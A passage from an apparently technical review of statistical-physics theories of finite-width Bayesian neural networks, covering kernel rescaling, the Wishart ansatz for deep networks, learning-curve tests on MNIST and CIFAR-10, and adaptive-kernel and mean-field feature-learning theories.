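where K is now the infinite-width convolutional kernel. The second term is the average of the first over labels drawn from an infinitely wide random network. A pair of positions therefore gains weight when similarities between those patches match the labels better than they would for random labels. Local filters without weight sharing can emphasise useful positions but cannot compare different ones.

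These weights, unlike a common factor, do not cancel from the average prediction at zero temperature, so finite width can improve the bias. Aiudi and colleagues tested this on 500 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, using a large λ₁ to suppress the variance. The fully connected network's error fell steadily with width and levelled off near a load of 1. Convolutional networks had the lowest error at about 50 filters, and adding more raised it towards the infinite-width value. Finite width helped them, as the theory suggests, but the comparison was only qualitative. With 50 filters there are ten examples per filter, far outside the range of the small-load formula.

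The hidden layers also changed differently in fully connected and convolutional networks. For fully connected networks, the theory gives an order-1/N change in the average hidden kernel, as it does for linear ones. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* distinguishes this average kernel from the renormalised kernel, which also reflects the trained output weights. Aiudi and colleagues trained tanh networks on random Gaussian inputs with P = N. As the networks grew, the variance of the changes in the hidden similarities fell as 1/N² in the fully connected networks but did not vanish in the convolutional ones. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, so this difference does not depend on sampling from the Gibbs distribution.

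Without pooling or extra regularisation, the convolutional networks of Lee and colleagues did worse than the corresponding kernels, so weight sharing alone does not guarantee an advantage.

### Several outputs share a hidden layer

An infinitely wide network with D outputs behaves like D separate networks, even though the outputs share every hidden unit. In *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024) study the case where P is comparable to N. There, the factor q becomes a D × D matrix Q, and the kernel between output a at x and output b at x′ is Q_ab K(x, x′). At zero temperature, each eigenvalue of Q obeys the single-output equation, as in deep linear networks.

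The matrix can be measured directly, because the average of v_a·v_b/N is Q_ab/λ₁, where v_a is the list of weights leading into output a. Baglioni and colleagues checked this on 1,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images with ten outputs, one per class, at T = 0.01. At a load of 0.1, the overlaps between the weights for different classes were very small. At a load of 1, the weights for cars, ships and trucks had negative overlaps with one another, about −0.1 per hidden unit, in quantitative agreement with the theory. Pictures of vehicles produce similar hidden responses, so the output weights have to differ strongly to tell them apart.

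They also compared predicted and sampled test errors for two to ten classes, with P = 1,000 and widths N up to about 10,000. The agreement was again very good except at small N. The correlations barely reduce squared error. At zero temperature, Q cancels from the average prediction, and the total variance depends only on the sum of Q's diagonal entries, which an infinite network with a suitable λ₁ can match. At positive temperature, Q can also change the average prediction.

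A comparison with ordinary training also suggests that finite width helps little here. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks with Adam and carefully tuned settings on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet whose images they had first passed through a pretrained network. The best infinite-width predictions did about as well as the trained networks, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 at a load of about 15. The two no longer matched on a synthetic task with only 12 inputs, where P was far larger than N0. With more hidden layers, the kernel can change in ways that a single factor cannot describe, a problem Baglioni and colleagues took up in 2026.

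## Many trained nonlinear layers with width proportional to data

In a fully connected network with one nonlinear hidden layer and one output, finite width only multiplies the NNGP kernel by a single factor. With more layers, each layer's kernel depends on the random kernel of the layer below, and the Gaussian argument for one layer is no longer enough for the whole calculation. Earlier theories either reused the result for linear networks or expanded around infinite width. In May 2026, Baglioni and colleagues proposed an approximate solution and tested it on networks with up to about ten hidden layers.

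### A guess from linear networks

ReLU units, like linear units, scale with their input: ReLU(γx) = γ ReLU(x) for any positive γ. Multiplying the kernel of one ReLU layer by a factor u therefore multiplies the average kernel of the next layer by u as well. In a deep linear network, integrating out a layer multiplies the kernel below it by such a factor. Li and Sompolinsky guessed, without deriving it, that a ReLU network might obey nearly the same equation. They kept the deep linear equation for u and replaced the linear kernel with the NNGP kernel of the ReLU network.

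For one hidden layer, the guess matched simulations on MNIST digits and on a noisy linear teacher, even with about ten examples per hidden unit. It also held with more examples than input dimensions, where a linear network could not have fitted the labels. It failed when Li and Sompolinsky made the input dimension so small that the number of weights, roughly N·N0, came close to the number of examples. The simulated error then had a double-descent peak, whereas the error predicted by the formula can only rise or only fall as width grows.

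The formula was far better than the infinite-width theory up to about five layers, then broke down. Baglioni and colleagues put its tested range at around 100 examples and fewer than five layers. Li and Sompolinsky had expected a limit on depth. The NNGP kernel of a very deep network approaches a fixed shape that retains little information about the inputs, so they thought finite width would have to change the kernel's shape as well as its size.

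### Expansions in depth over width

The mathematician Boris Hanin and the physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida took a more systematic route, which treats the ratio of depth to width as a small number. In a random network, each layer multiplies the overall size of the signal by a random factor that differs from 1 by about 1/√N. Over L layers these factors build up a variance of order L/N. Fitting P labels amplifies the effect, and the corrections to the infinite-width theory are then of order LP/N, or αL. To first order,

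error = infinite-width error + αL × correction.

This requires αL to be well below 1. A network with ten layers and as many examples as units per layer has αL = 10, so the neglected terms may not be small.

### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution, justified afterwards by how well it works. The one proposed by Baglioni and colleagues concerns the kernels of a random network before training. Let all weights have variance 1/λ, and let K(ℓ) be the actual kernel of hidden layer ℓ, the P × P table with entries

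(1/(λN)) Σᵢ σ(hᵢₘ)σ(hᵢₙ),

where hᵢₘ is the number arriving at unit i for example m. The table K(0) holds the input similarities xₘ·xₙ/(λN0). If K(ℓ−1) is known, the lists of P numbers arriving at different units of layer ℓ are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance K(ℓ−1). A random network therefore amounts to a chain of L random tables, and its outputs are Gaussian with covariance K(L). As in the one-layer calculation, finding Z requires the average of exp(−½ t·K(L)t) for a list t of P auxiliary numbers.

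In a linear network, K(ℓ) is a sample covariance of N Gaussian vectors, so it follows a Wishart distribution whose mean is proportional to K(ℓ−1). For any fixed vector t, the ratio of t·K(ℓ)t to its mean is then a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. One number per layer is enough in the linear case because the distribution of this ratio depends on neither t nor K(ℓ−1).

A nonlinear layer has a different mean and a different pattern of fluctuations. Its mean is Θ(K(ℓ−1)), where Θ is one step of the NNGP recursion. The exact fluctuations are intractable, and the ansatz replaces them with Wishart fluctuations. It treats each lower layer the same way, after the layers above have passed its fluctuations on. The calculation then runs from the output to the input:

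1. Replace t·K(L)t by q_L times t·Θ(K(L−1))t, where q_L is a chi-squared variable divided by N.
2. Treat Θ(K(L−1)) as a Wishart table with mean Θ(Θ(K(L−2))), which gives an independent factor q_(L−1).
3. Continue down to the inputs. The result is t·K(L)t = Q t·Kt, where K is the NNGP kernel of the full network and Q is the product of the L factors.
4. Integrate over t, which is now a Gaussian integral.

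Step 2 also ignores a shift of order 1/N in the mean, because the average of Θ over random tables is not exactly Θ of the average table. What remains is an integral of e^(−NS/2) over the L factors, with the effective action

S = Σ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (1/N)[log det(QK + T·I) + y·(QK + T·I)⁻¹y].

For L = 1, this is the one-layer action. The network makes the same predictions as Gaussian process regression with the kernel QK evaluated at the minimum of S.

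The ansatz requires only that t·K(L)t behave as it would if K(L) were a Wishart table, for the lists t that dominate the integral. It does not treat the units as Gaussian with a fixed covariance, which would lead back to the infinite-width theory.

ReLU is harder to treat because its outputs are never negative. Their nonzero mean adds one very large eigenvalue, of order P, to the kernel, so a strict calculation would need a more complicated, non-central Wishart distribution. Baglioni and colleagues argue that this eigenvalue suppresses exactly those lists t that would be sensitive to the mean, so its effect on the fluctuations fades as 1/P. In numerical solutions for one ReLU layer on Gaussian data, the difference between calculations with the simpler and non-central distributions shrank as 1/P. Elsewhere they found small differences only at around 50 examples. With the simpler distribution,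 ReLU networks follow exactly the formula that Li and Sompolinsky had guessed.

Pacelli and colleagues had already derived a deep effective action, but their factors sit inside the recursion. For two layers with the weight variances absorbed into Θ, their kernel is q₂Θ(q₁Θ(K(0))), whereas the ansatz gives q₁q₂Θ(Θ(K(0))). The two expressions are equal for ReLU, because multiplying the input of Θ by a factor multiplies its output by the same factor. They differ for a saturating unit such as erf, because a larger input pushes more units towards their limits and changes the shape of the next kernel. Finite width can therefore change the average prediction even at zero temperature in the nested version, but not in the ansatz.

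### The zero-temperature solution

With equal widths, all the factors take the same value q at the minimum. At zero temperature this value satisfies

1 − q = α(1 − s/q^L), with s = y·K⁻¹y/P and Q = q^L.

This is the deep linear equation with the NNGP kernel substituted in and σ² set to 1, since K already contains the weight variances. It has exactly one positive solution at every load and depth. As before, Q moves from 1 towards s as the load grows, and it multiplies the variance without changing the average prediction.

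The table gives Q for s = 4 and, for comparison, the first-order approximation in αL, Q ≈ 1 + αL(s − 1).

| Hidden layers | Q at α = 0.1 | First order | Q at α = 1 | First order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.3 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.9 | 2.83 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 4.0 | 3.53 | 31 |

The true solution never exceeds s, but the first-order result grows without limit. Deeper networks also depart from the infinite-width theory at smaller loads. With s = 4, Q is halfway between 1 and 4 at a load of 2.5 for one layer, 0.60 for three layers and 0.16 for ten. At fixed s, adding layers therefore has much the same effect as adding data, as in deep linear networks.

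In a nonlinear network, however, s changes with depth because the NNGP kernel does. Pacelli and colleagues showed this in ReLU networks trained on 100 examples at a load of 0.1. The kernel shrank towards zero as depth increased, so its inverse and s eventually became large for any task. Finite networks could beat the infinite-width prediction only where s was below 1, which happened on MNIST with fewer than three layers and never on CIFAR-10.

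Under the ansatz, a single-output network of any depth makes the same predictions as an infinitely wide network whose output weights have Q times the variance. As with one fully connected layer, a finite-width network therefore cannot outperform an infinitely wide one with the best output-weight variance.

### Kernel fluctuations in random networks

The ansatz makes a prediction about untrained networks that requires no labels. Choose a list t at random, generate many random networks, and measure Q as the ratio of t·K(L)t to t·Kt. The probability of a value Q should fall off as

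exp(−NL·I(Q^(1/L))), with I(x) = ½(x − 1 − log x).

The function in the exponent, L·I(Q^(1/L)), is the rate function. Most random networks have Q close to 1, but training selects unusual ones. For s = 4, a load of 1 and three layers of 200 units, the trained network has Q = 2.83. The probability that a random network has a Q this large is about e^(−20), or two in a billion. An accurate description of typical fluctuations is therefore not enough, and networks in the tail are too rare to test it by random sampling.

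To reach the tail, Baglioni and colleagues gave each network an extra weight proportional to a power of its Q, which makes rare values common in the sample. They increased the power in small steps, measured the average of log Q at each step, and integrated the averages to recover the original probabilities. The method uses the ansatz only to choose the range of powers, so the recovered probabilities would reveal an error in the ansatz. They applied it to CIFAR-10, MNIST and Gaussian inputs with up to 500 examples, at a load of 1.

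The measured rate function was clearly lopsided, as predicted. It rose steeply below Q = 1 and slowly above it, whereas ordinary Gaussian fluctuations would give a parabola. But it did not match the ansatz exactly, and the discrepancy grew with depth. For erf networks with three and five layers, large values of Q were slightly rarer than predicted on the two image sets, while the agreement on Gaussian inputs was nearly quantitative. For ReLU networks the error was larger, and both large and small values of Q were more common than predicted.

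The case of a single input suggests why the errors for the two activations have opposite signs. For a linear unit, the variance of the squared response is twice the square of its mean, as in the Wishart distribution. For a ReLU unit the ratio is 5 instead of 2, because half the responses are zero and the rest must be larger to give the same mean. For a unit that saturates completely, the ratio is 0. Summing over many different inputs brings the last layer closer to the Wishart value, but deep layers make inputs more alike, so some of the excess probably remains.

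Agreement can also depend on the direction of t. Baglioni and colleagues constructed inputs that all have the same positive similarity to one another. Along the direction that weights every example equally, the response of an erf layer has an upper bound, so Q is bounded too. The ansatz assigns some probability to every positive Q, so it is wrong along this direction, even for an arbitrarily wide network. The ansatz remains usable because this is only one of P directions and contributes a term of order log P to log Z, compared with a total of order P. In a simulation with 500 such examples, the predicted errors were accurate even though the labels pointed along this direction.

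### Learning curves for up to ten layers

The main tests used networks with 200 units in every hidden layer and a single output, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. The tasks were to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST and cars from planes in greyscale CIFAR-10, and to learn a noiseless linear teacher from 300-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Training sets had up to 500 examples, a load of 2.5. Weights had variance 1 in the erf networks and the critical value of 2 in the ReLU networks.

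Baglioni and colleagues ran Langevin chains of around ten million steps. They repeated many of the measurements with the No-U-Turn sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that stops each trajectory when it starts to double back. In a five-layer ReLU network, two independent chains agreed with each other and with the theory on the mean and spread of the prediction for individual test images. Before such experiments, many researchers doubted that anyone could reliably sample the weights of deep networks.

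The infinite-width theory became steadily worse as the load increased, and at high loads it failed even for shallow networks. The ansatz followed the measured errors much more closely. To put a number on the improvement, Baglioni and colleagues calculated

R² = 1 − (squared relative errors of the ansatz)/(squared relative errors of the infinite-width theory),

summing over all the measured points. A value of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on infinite width. Averaged over the three datasets, R² was 0.990 for the training error and 0.953 for the test error of erf networks, and 0.978 and 0.970 for ReLU networks. In this sense the ansatz explains 95 to 99 per cent of the departure from infinite width. The index is generous, though, because it squares the errors. At 0.953, the typical error of the ansatz is still 22 per cent as large as that of the infinite-width theory.

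For ReLU networks, this is the same formula that Li and Sompolinsky saw fail beyond about five layers. It works in deeper networks here, so depth alone does not set the limit, and the task, the load and the weight variance must matter too.

On Gaussian data, the measured error of the ReLU networks crossed the infinite-width curve near three layers, and the ansatz predicted the crossing in the same place. Baglioni and colleagues take this as proof that the effect lies beyond a first-order correction, because a correction equal to αL times a constant has the same sign at every depth and the curves could never cross. But the coefficient of αL may vary with depth. In the first-order version of the ansatz, it contains the factor s − 1, which changes sign if s passes through 1 as the network deepens. The crossing therefore rules out only a correction with a fixed coefficient. A more general objection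 to first-order theories is the size of the correction, which for Q in the table above is already five times too large at a load of 1 and three layers.

### Ten classes

With D outputs, each factor becomes a D × D Wishart matrix, and Q is a suitably ordered product of these matrices. Baglioni and colleagues tested this case on all ten classes of FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing. Their networks had one to five hidden layers with 250 erf units each, and were trained on 500 examples.

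With squared error, training and test error fell as the networks became deeper, and the predicted test error stayed within 5 per cent of the measured value. The predicted training loss had a small but systematic error for the deeper networks. Finite-size effects may explain part of it, because a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix has 55 independent entries, which is a lot to determine by a saddle point with only 500 examples.

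For classification, the same team trained the networks with cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class. This makes the integral over the outputs non-Gaussian, so they approximated it by a Gaussian around its peak. A numerical check of this approximation at four layers changed the result by less than 1 per cent. From one to five layers, training accuracy rose from 93 to over 99 per cent while test accuracy fell from 75 to 73.5 per cent. The theory reproduced both trends. Depth therefore reduced test accuracy even though it improved another measure of test performance for the same images and architecture.

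### Deep convolutional networks

In a convolutional network with one hidden layer, finite width reweights pairs of image positions. In a deeper network, information from a position can reach the output along several paths. For example, a 2 × 2 filter with stride 1 turns a 3 × 3 grid into a 2 × 2 grid, and sixteen paths connect the four final positions to the nine earlier ones. Under the ansatz, the kernel becomes a sum over pairs of paths, weighted by the matrix Q. With infinitely many channels, only pairs of identical paths contribute.

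Baglioni and colleagues need a further approximation for this extension. A nonlinear layer changes the similarity between two positions by some ratio, and they hold this ratio at its infinite-width value while Q varies. They tested the result on pictures of pullovers and coats, with 500 training examples, using a three-layer ReLU network and a four-layer erf network. Fewer channels reduced the training error but raised the test error, and the theory captured both effects. So finite width doesn't always help convolutional networks, although it helped the one-layer networks of Aiudi and colleagues on cars and planes.

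A stricter test compares predictions for individual images. At 125 channels, or four examples per channel, finite width noticeably changed the average prediction for many test images. The theory predicted much of this change image by image, which no single overall factor could do near zero temperature.

The ten-class results were more mixed. For a three-layer erf classifier, test accuracy had a shallow maximum at an intermediate number of channels. The theory reproduced this maximum but exaggerated many of the shifts in the class scores. For a ReLU classifier that averaged its last layer over positions, the theory underestimated both training and test accuracy, largely because it predicted too much variance. A linear version of the same network served as a control, since the Wishart distributions are exact there. The theory predicted its mean scores closely but underestimated their variances.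 The saddle point for this network involves 756 independent numbers, more than there are training examples, so some of the error in the ten-class tests probably does not come from the ansatz.

### Standard and mean-field scaling compared

Mean-field scaling divides the output by a further factor of √N. In the Bayesian theory, this is the same as dividing the variance of the output weights by N, so the effective action needs no new terms. The temperature must also be divided by N, or the prior would outweigh the labels. At any positive temperature, the two scalings define different statistical models, so any comparison between them depends partly on convention.

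Baglioni and colleagues compared the scalings in ReLU networks with four hidden layers, trained on 1,000 images of cars and planes. The ansatz predicted the test error well under both scalings. Mean-field scaling gave a substantially lower error, nearly all because of a smaller variance. The squared error of the average prediction was about the same.

With 4,000 units per layer, mean-field scaling divides the infinite-width kernel by 4,000, and training then multiplies it by Q = 238.5. The resulting kernel is about one seventeenth of the infinite-width kernel under standard scaling. A smaller kernel means a smaller variance, and choosing a smaller variance for the output weights would have the same effect.

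Training still changed the hidden layers a great deal. In the last hidden layer, images of the same class became much more similar to one another than to images of the other class. The theory's kernel QK lacks this structure but still predicted the error. The same apparent contradiction occurs in deep linear networks, where the rescaling of the output kernel and a label-dependent term in the hidden kernels are two descriptions of one effect. Strong class structure in a hidden layer is therefore not evidence that the network's average prediction has improved. Baglioni and colleagues recommend comparing any theory of feature learning with the ansatz as well as with infinite width, because a single factor already accounts for most of the gap between finite and infinite networks.

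The evidence for mean-field scaling comes from one task, and sampling was difficult at the very low temperatures this scaling required. In a run with 2,500 units and a temperature of 0.00004, two chains of eight million steps still gave different average errors. The theory held approximately for most test images in that run, but a minority deviated clearly from it.

### Gradual drift on Gaussian data

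At a load of 2.5, the predictions agreed very well with experiment for networks with one hidden layer. On Gaussian inputs, the predictions for ReLU networks began to deviate beyond three layers, and the discrepancy grew smoothly with depth. The predictions for erf networks drifted similarly at larger depths, but the predicted test error was never more than 5 to 8 per cent off. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theory remained accurate beyond three layers at this load.

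Small errors in each layer could add up to such a drift. Camilli and colleagues' bound for a different setting grows as L/√N, which suggests how the errors could accumulate. Baglioni and colleagues expect the same growth with L here, but not necessarily the same dependence on N. They also consider two more specific possible causes. One is that the spread of Q in random networks differs from the predicted spread, as the measurements on untrained ReLU networks show. The other is that the fluctuations depend on direction, in which case no single factor could describe them.

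Finite size is a third possible explanation, because 200 units is not many and finite-size effects also accumulate over layers. Larger networks at the same load would help separate the explanations, because a finite-size error should shrink as N, N0 and P grow together, while an error in the ansatz should remain. If the errors do accumulate, networks deeper than those tested so far would show the same drift on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

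### A sudden fall in error at six layers

The other failure appears abruptly as depth increases. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks on cars and planes at a load of 2.5 and a temperature of 0.01. The measured errors followed the smooth curve of the ansatz up to five hidden layers, but at six layers both training and test error fell sharply below it. Neither the ansatz nor the infinite-width theory predicts this drop.

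In the sampling runs, the error of a network with six or more layers first fell to a plateau, where it fluctuated around a steady value as it would in equilibrium. Much later, it dropped to a lower level and never returned to the plateau. Averages taken over the plateau alone continued the trend from shallower networks and agreed with the ansatz. The theory thus describes the plateau, which is a metastable state.

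A faulty sampler could produce such a pattern, so the team used two more samplers besides Langevin sampling and the No-U-Turn sampler. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm proposes the same steps as Langevin sampling but accepts or rejects each one, which removes the step-size error. The preconditioned Crank-Nicolson algorithm uses no gradient. It mixes the current weights with a fresh draw from the prior, then accepts or rejects the result based on the change in loss.

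All four agreed on the averages but differed in how long the plateau lasted. It lasted a few hundred steps for the No-U-Turn sampler, whose steps cover much more distance, and up to millions of updates for the others.

The fall might also have been an artifact of small networks, in which case it should have weakened as the networks grew. Baglioni and colleagues increased the width and the number of examples together, keeping the load at 2.5, and the fall became more pronounced. This is consistent with a genuine phase transition, although a few sizes cannot establish what happens in the infinite-size limit.

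The cause is unknown, and Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism in the literature that would explain it. The ansatz cannot explain it either, because its effective action has a single minimum at every load and depth. Describing a second state would require at least one more order parameter, measuring something other than the kernel's overall scale. The plateau resembles the symmetric phase of the committee machine, which also persists after a better state becomes available. But committee machines with continuous weights specialise only when there are about as many examples as weights. A six-layer network with 784 inputs and 200 units per layer has about 357,000 weights, and these networks learned from only 500 examples.

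It is also uncertain whether the lower level is the true equilibrium or another long-lived state. Standard checks cannot settle this. In a seven-layer network, the usual test for independent samples indicated equilibrium both on the plateau and after the fall. The predictions for individual test images were also similar in the two states. The same doubt applies to the shallower networks, where the theory seemed to succeed, because a run that looks settled after ten million steps may still be on a plateau.

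## Theories that follow the kernel of every layer

The ansatz reduces each hidden layer to one number, so it cannot describe a layer that makes some pairs of inputs more alike and others less. An older line of theories instead treats the whole P × P kernel of every hidden layer as unknown and solves coupled equations for all the kernels at once. Most of these theories use mean-field scaling, under which the hidden layers adapt even at infinite width.

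### Equations for an infinitely wide network

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, keep the training set fixed while the width N goes to infinity. They divide the output by γN, where γ sets the strength of feature learning. The network becomes lazy as γ goes to zero, and γ = 1 is ordinary mean-field scaling. They multiply the loss by γ²N because otherwise the prior would overwhelm the labels.

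Let all weights have prior variance 1. K(ℓ) is the table of average products σ(hₘ)σ(hₙ) over the units of layer ℓ, where hₘ is the number arriving at a unit for example m. K(0) holds the input similarities xₘ·xₙ/N0. Integrating out the weights leaves these kernels and L further P × P tables B(ℓ), which carry information about the labels back from the output. At the saddle point:

1. The list h of P numbers arriving at a unit in layer ℓ has a density proportional to exp(−½ h·K(ℓ−1)⁻¹h + ½ σ(h)·B(ℓ)σ(h)).
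2. K(ℓ) is the average of σ(h)σ(h)ᵀ over this density.
3. In the last hidden layer, B(L) = γ²aaᵀ, with a = (K(L) + T·I)⁻¹y.
4. In the layers below, B(ℓ) = K(ℓ)⁻¹[⟨hhᵀ⟩ − K(ℓ)]K(ℓ)⁻¹, where h now belongs to layer ℓ+1.

The prediction for a new input x is k(x)·a, where k(x) lists the adapted kernel's values between x and each training input. If every B is zero, the densities are Gaussian and the equations reduce to the NNGP recursion. Otherwise, the extra exponential in step 1 increases the share of units whose responses line up with a. At positive temperature, a is the list of training errors divided by T, so these units respond to what the network still gets wrong.

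### A case small enough to solve by hand

Take one hidden layer of units that output the sign of h, zero temperature, and three training inputs at right angles to one another, all with label 1. A unit's three responses form one of eight sign patterns, which are equally likely in a random network. By symmetry a = (s, s, s), so the extra exponent is 9γ²s²/2 for the two unanimous patterns and γ²s²/2 for the other six. The share of unanimous units is therefore

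p = e^(4γ²s²) / (e^(4γ²s²) + 3).

Any two training inputs then have a similarity of q = (4p − 1)/3, and fitting the labels requires s = 1/(1 + 2q). The table gives the solution and the predictions for two new inputs. A teacher perceptron with weights x₁ + x₂ + x₃ would label both inputs 1.

| γ | Unanimous units | Similarity q | Prediction at x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Prediction at x₁ + x₂ − x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
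| 0 | 25% | 0 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.39 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.55 |

Both predictions move towards the teacher's answer. A rescaled kernel would reproduce the first row whatever its scale factor, because the factor cancels at zero temperature. Even feature learning cannot raise the second prediction above 0.57, however large γ becomes, because the three examples do not determine where a unanimous unit's weights point within the region that gives unanimous responses.

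### When adaptation amounts to rescaling

For linear networks, these equations lead back to a rescaled kernel. With one hidden layer they reduce to

K(1)⁻¹ = K(0)⁻¹ − γ²aaᵀ.

Inverting this gives K(1)a = uK(0)a, with u = 1/(1 − γ²a·K(0)a). The network therefore makes exactly the same predictions as regression with the kernel uK(0), even though K(1) has gained a component along the labels. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls these two kinds of change kernel adaptation and kernel rescaling, and describes the same reduction of adaptation to rescaling for the average output of linear networks.

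Depth changes how the adaptation is distributed. For inputs with K(0) = I and labels with |y| = 1, Lauditi and colleagues find at zero temperature that

y·K(ℓ)y = c(ℓ) = (1 + γ²/c(L))^ℓ.

With three hidden layers and γ² = 8, the values are 2, 4 and 8, compared with 1 in a lazy network. The layers nearest the output adapt most, and the overlap with the labels grows exponentially from layer to layer. Langevin sampling of networks with 1,024 units per layer showed the same growth.

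### Tests on images, and the cost of solving the equations

Lauditi and colleagues trained nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units to tell planes from cars in CIFAR-10. At γ = 0.3, the theory matched the networks' test loss as the training set grew. With enough examples, the adapted kernel had a lower loss than the NNGP kernel. The comparison used only the NNGP's average prediction, so lower variance cannot explain the gain. In a narrow range of small training sets, the NNGP kernel did better because the adapted features overfitted.

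The average prediction improved in this experiment, whereas nearly all the gain in the mean-field test of Baglioni and colleagues came from lower variance. The two experiments used different depths and scaled the temperature differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

A test with five hidden ReLU layers and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images is weaker evidence. Lauditi and colleagues first trained the network, measured its kernels, and started the solver from those kernels with some noise added. The solver returned to the measured kernels, which shows that they are a stable solution of the equations but not that they could have been found without training the network.

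The starting point matters because the problem is large. Five layers and 1,000 examples require ten symmetric tables with about 5 million independent entries in total, roughly the number of weights in a network with 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 1,000 units. Baglioni and colleagues object that the method therefore does not reduce the problem's dimension when P is proportional to N, and that the equations are hard to solve numerically. Each update also requires averages over a non-Gaussian density in P dimensions. Lauditi and colleagues estimate these averages by drawing Gaussian samples and weighting them by an exponential. When adaptation is strong, a few rare samples probably dominate the estimate, much as rare training sets dominate the annealed average.

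### Keeping the units Gaussian

In *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) avoid this sampling by assuming that a unit's pre-activations remain Gaussian after training, with a covariance that can adapt to the labels. The approximation should work when many directions of similar strength contribute to the kernel, and it also covers finite-width networks.

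In their simplest example, the equations reduce to one unknown. Each input consists of 20 patches of 64 random numbers, and the target applies one filter w* to every patch and adds up the results with random coefficients. The student is a convolutional network with one hidden layer of erf units and C channels. Only the variance of its filters along w* changes, by a factor V. The list a is a multiple b of the labels, and

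b = 1/(T + PkV), V = 1/(1 − χ), χ = P²b²k/C,

where k is the infinite-width kernel's eigenvalue for linear functions. The number χ measures feature learning. If the network fits poorly, b and χ are large, so the filters grow along w*. Their growth improves the fit and lowers b, which keeps χ below 1.

A first-order expansion in 1/C leaves out this feedback. For 1,600 examples, it gives χ as 633/C, or 1.98 at 320 channels, which would make the variance negative. The full equations gave accurate predictions at both 320 and 640 channels. They were also accurate where the root-mean-square test error was only about half that of the infinite-width network.

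Seroussi and colleagues also trained fully connected student networks with two hidden layers on 1,024 examples with 128 inputs each. The teacher had one unit in each hidden layer, and the students used a version of mean-field scaling. The variance of the students' first-layer weights rose to two or three times its infinite-width value along the teacher's direction and stayed unchanged in all others. As width increased, the predicted training loss and weight variances converged to the measured values. Under standard scaling, such networks would learn features noticeably only if they had no more than a handful of units per layer, and the theory does not apply to networks that narrow.

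They checked the Gaussian assumption in a deeper convolutional network with 256 channels, trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. It held for most directions but failed for the strongest ones in the first two layers. The test compared distributions of responses rather than predicted and measured errors.

### Finite width under standard scaling

Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, derive a pair of recursions for standard scaling with P proportional to N. One carries the kernels forward from the inputs, and the other carries the tables B back from the output. In the last layer, with K the output kernel and T the label noise, B is proportional to

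(K + T·I)⁻¹(yyᵀ − K − T·I)(K + T·I)⁻¹.

Adaptation stops when K + T·I equals yyᵀ, the kernel that would reproduce the labels' own similarities.

They describe the recursions as exact in the proportional limit, but the recursions appear not to be exact for a linear network with one hidden layer. There, the label-dependent part of the kernel is yyᵀ/(Nu), as in Li and Sompolinsky's solution, but their equations give u = 1 + αr/u, while Li and Sompolinsky's give u = 1 − α + αr/u. At α = 0.5 and r = 4, u is 2 in the first case and 1.69 in the second. The discrepancy arises because a kernel has about P²/2 independent entries, too many for a saddle-point approximation when P is proportional to N. It disappears when P is much smaller than N.

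Fischer and colleagues kept their experiments in that safer range because they could solve the nonlinear equations only to first order. Their main example had 12 training inputs with 100 entries each and three hidden layers of 500 erf units. The task was a noisy version of XOR, in which the label depends on whether two features match. Both the theory and Langevin sampling gave an output kernel more similar to yyᵀ than the NNGP kernel is. The two results diverged as the training set grew or the network narrowed.

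The similarity measure ignores overall scale, so rescaling the kernel cannot produce this change. But the experiments did not measure test error, so they cannot show whether the adaptation lowered it.

The theory explains how weight variance affects adaptation. Feedback from the labels travels furthest through the layers at the critical variance, where signals neither die out nor become chaotic. But the mismatch at the output, which drives the feedback, is larger when the weights are small. In networks with 20 hidden layers, adaptation was therefore strongest well below the critical variance. At even lower variances, it dropped suddenly as the gradients vanished.

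### Coding schemes

A kernel averages over units, so it may not show how the units divide up a task. For example, a hidden layer with a single active unit for each of two classes has the same kernel, apart from an overall factor, as a layer in which half the units respond to one class and half to the other. van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, therefore calculate the distribution of single units under mean-field scaling, with both P and N large. They call the set of classes that activates a unit its code.

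They find three coding schemes, which depend on the activation function:

- In linear networks, every unit responds to every class, with a strength proportional to its output weights. The output weights have a Gaussian distribution.
- In sigmoidal networks, whose units have outputs between 0 and 1, many units share each code. One group might respond to the first two of three classes but not the third.
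- In ReLU networks, only a small number of units carry codes.

In the sigmoidal case, the output weights cluster around a few values, one for each code. Two units with different codes could swap roles without changing the output, but at low temperature a sampler does not move between the two arrangements. A Gaussian approximation with the right covariance could reproduce the kernel of such a layer but not the clustering of its output weights.

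The linear case also gives a learning-curve prediction. van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on 100 MNIST images of zeros, ones and twos. The theory matched the measured test error for each class, and the error was lower than that of the infinitely wide network under standard scaling. The average prediction was the same for both networks, so the improvement came entirely from lower variance. With 100 examples, the label-dependent part of the kernel is about ten times stronger in the second hidden layer than in the first.

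### Following training in time

All these calculations describe the Gibbs distribution, which a network reaches only after long training with noise. Dynamical mean-field theory describes the training run. Its saddle point is taken over whole training histories instead of final weights. In an infinitely wide network, each unit's history is an independent draw from one random process. The kernels compare responses at two times as well as for two inputs.

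For gradient descent with weight decay δ, the number arriving at a unit for example m obeys

hₘ(t) = e^(−δt)ξₘ(t) + γ ∫ e^(−δ(t−t′)) Σₙ rₙ(t′)gₙ(t′)Kₘₙ(t, t′) dt′,

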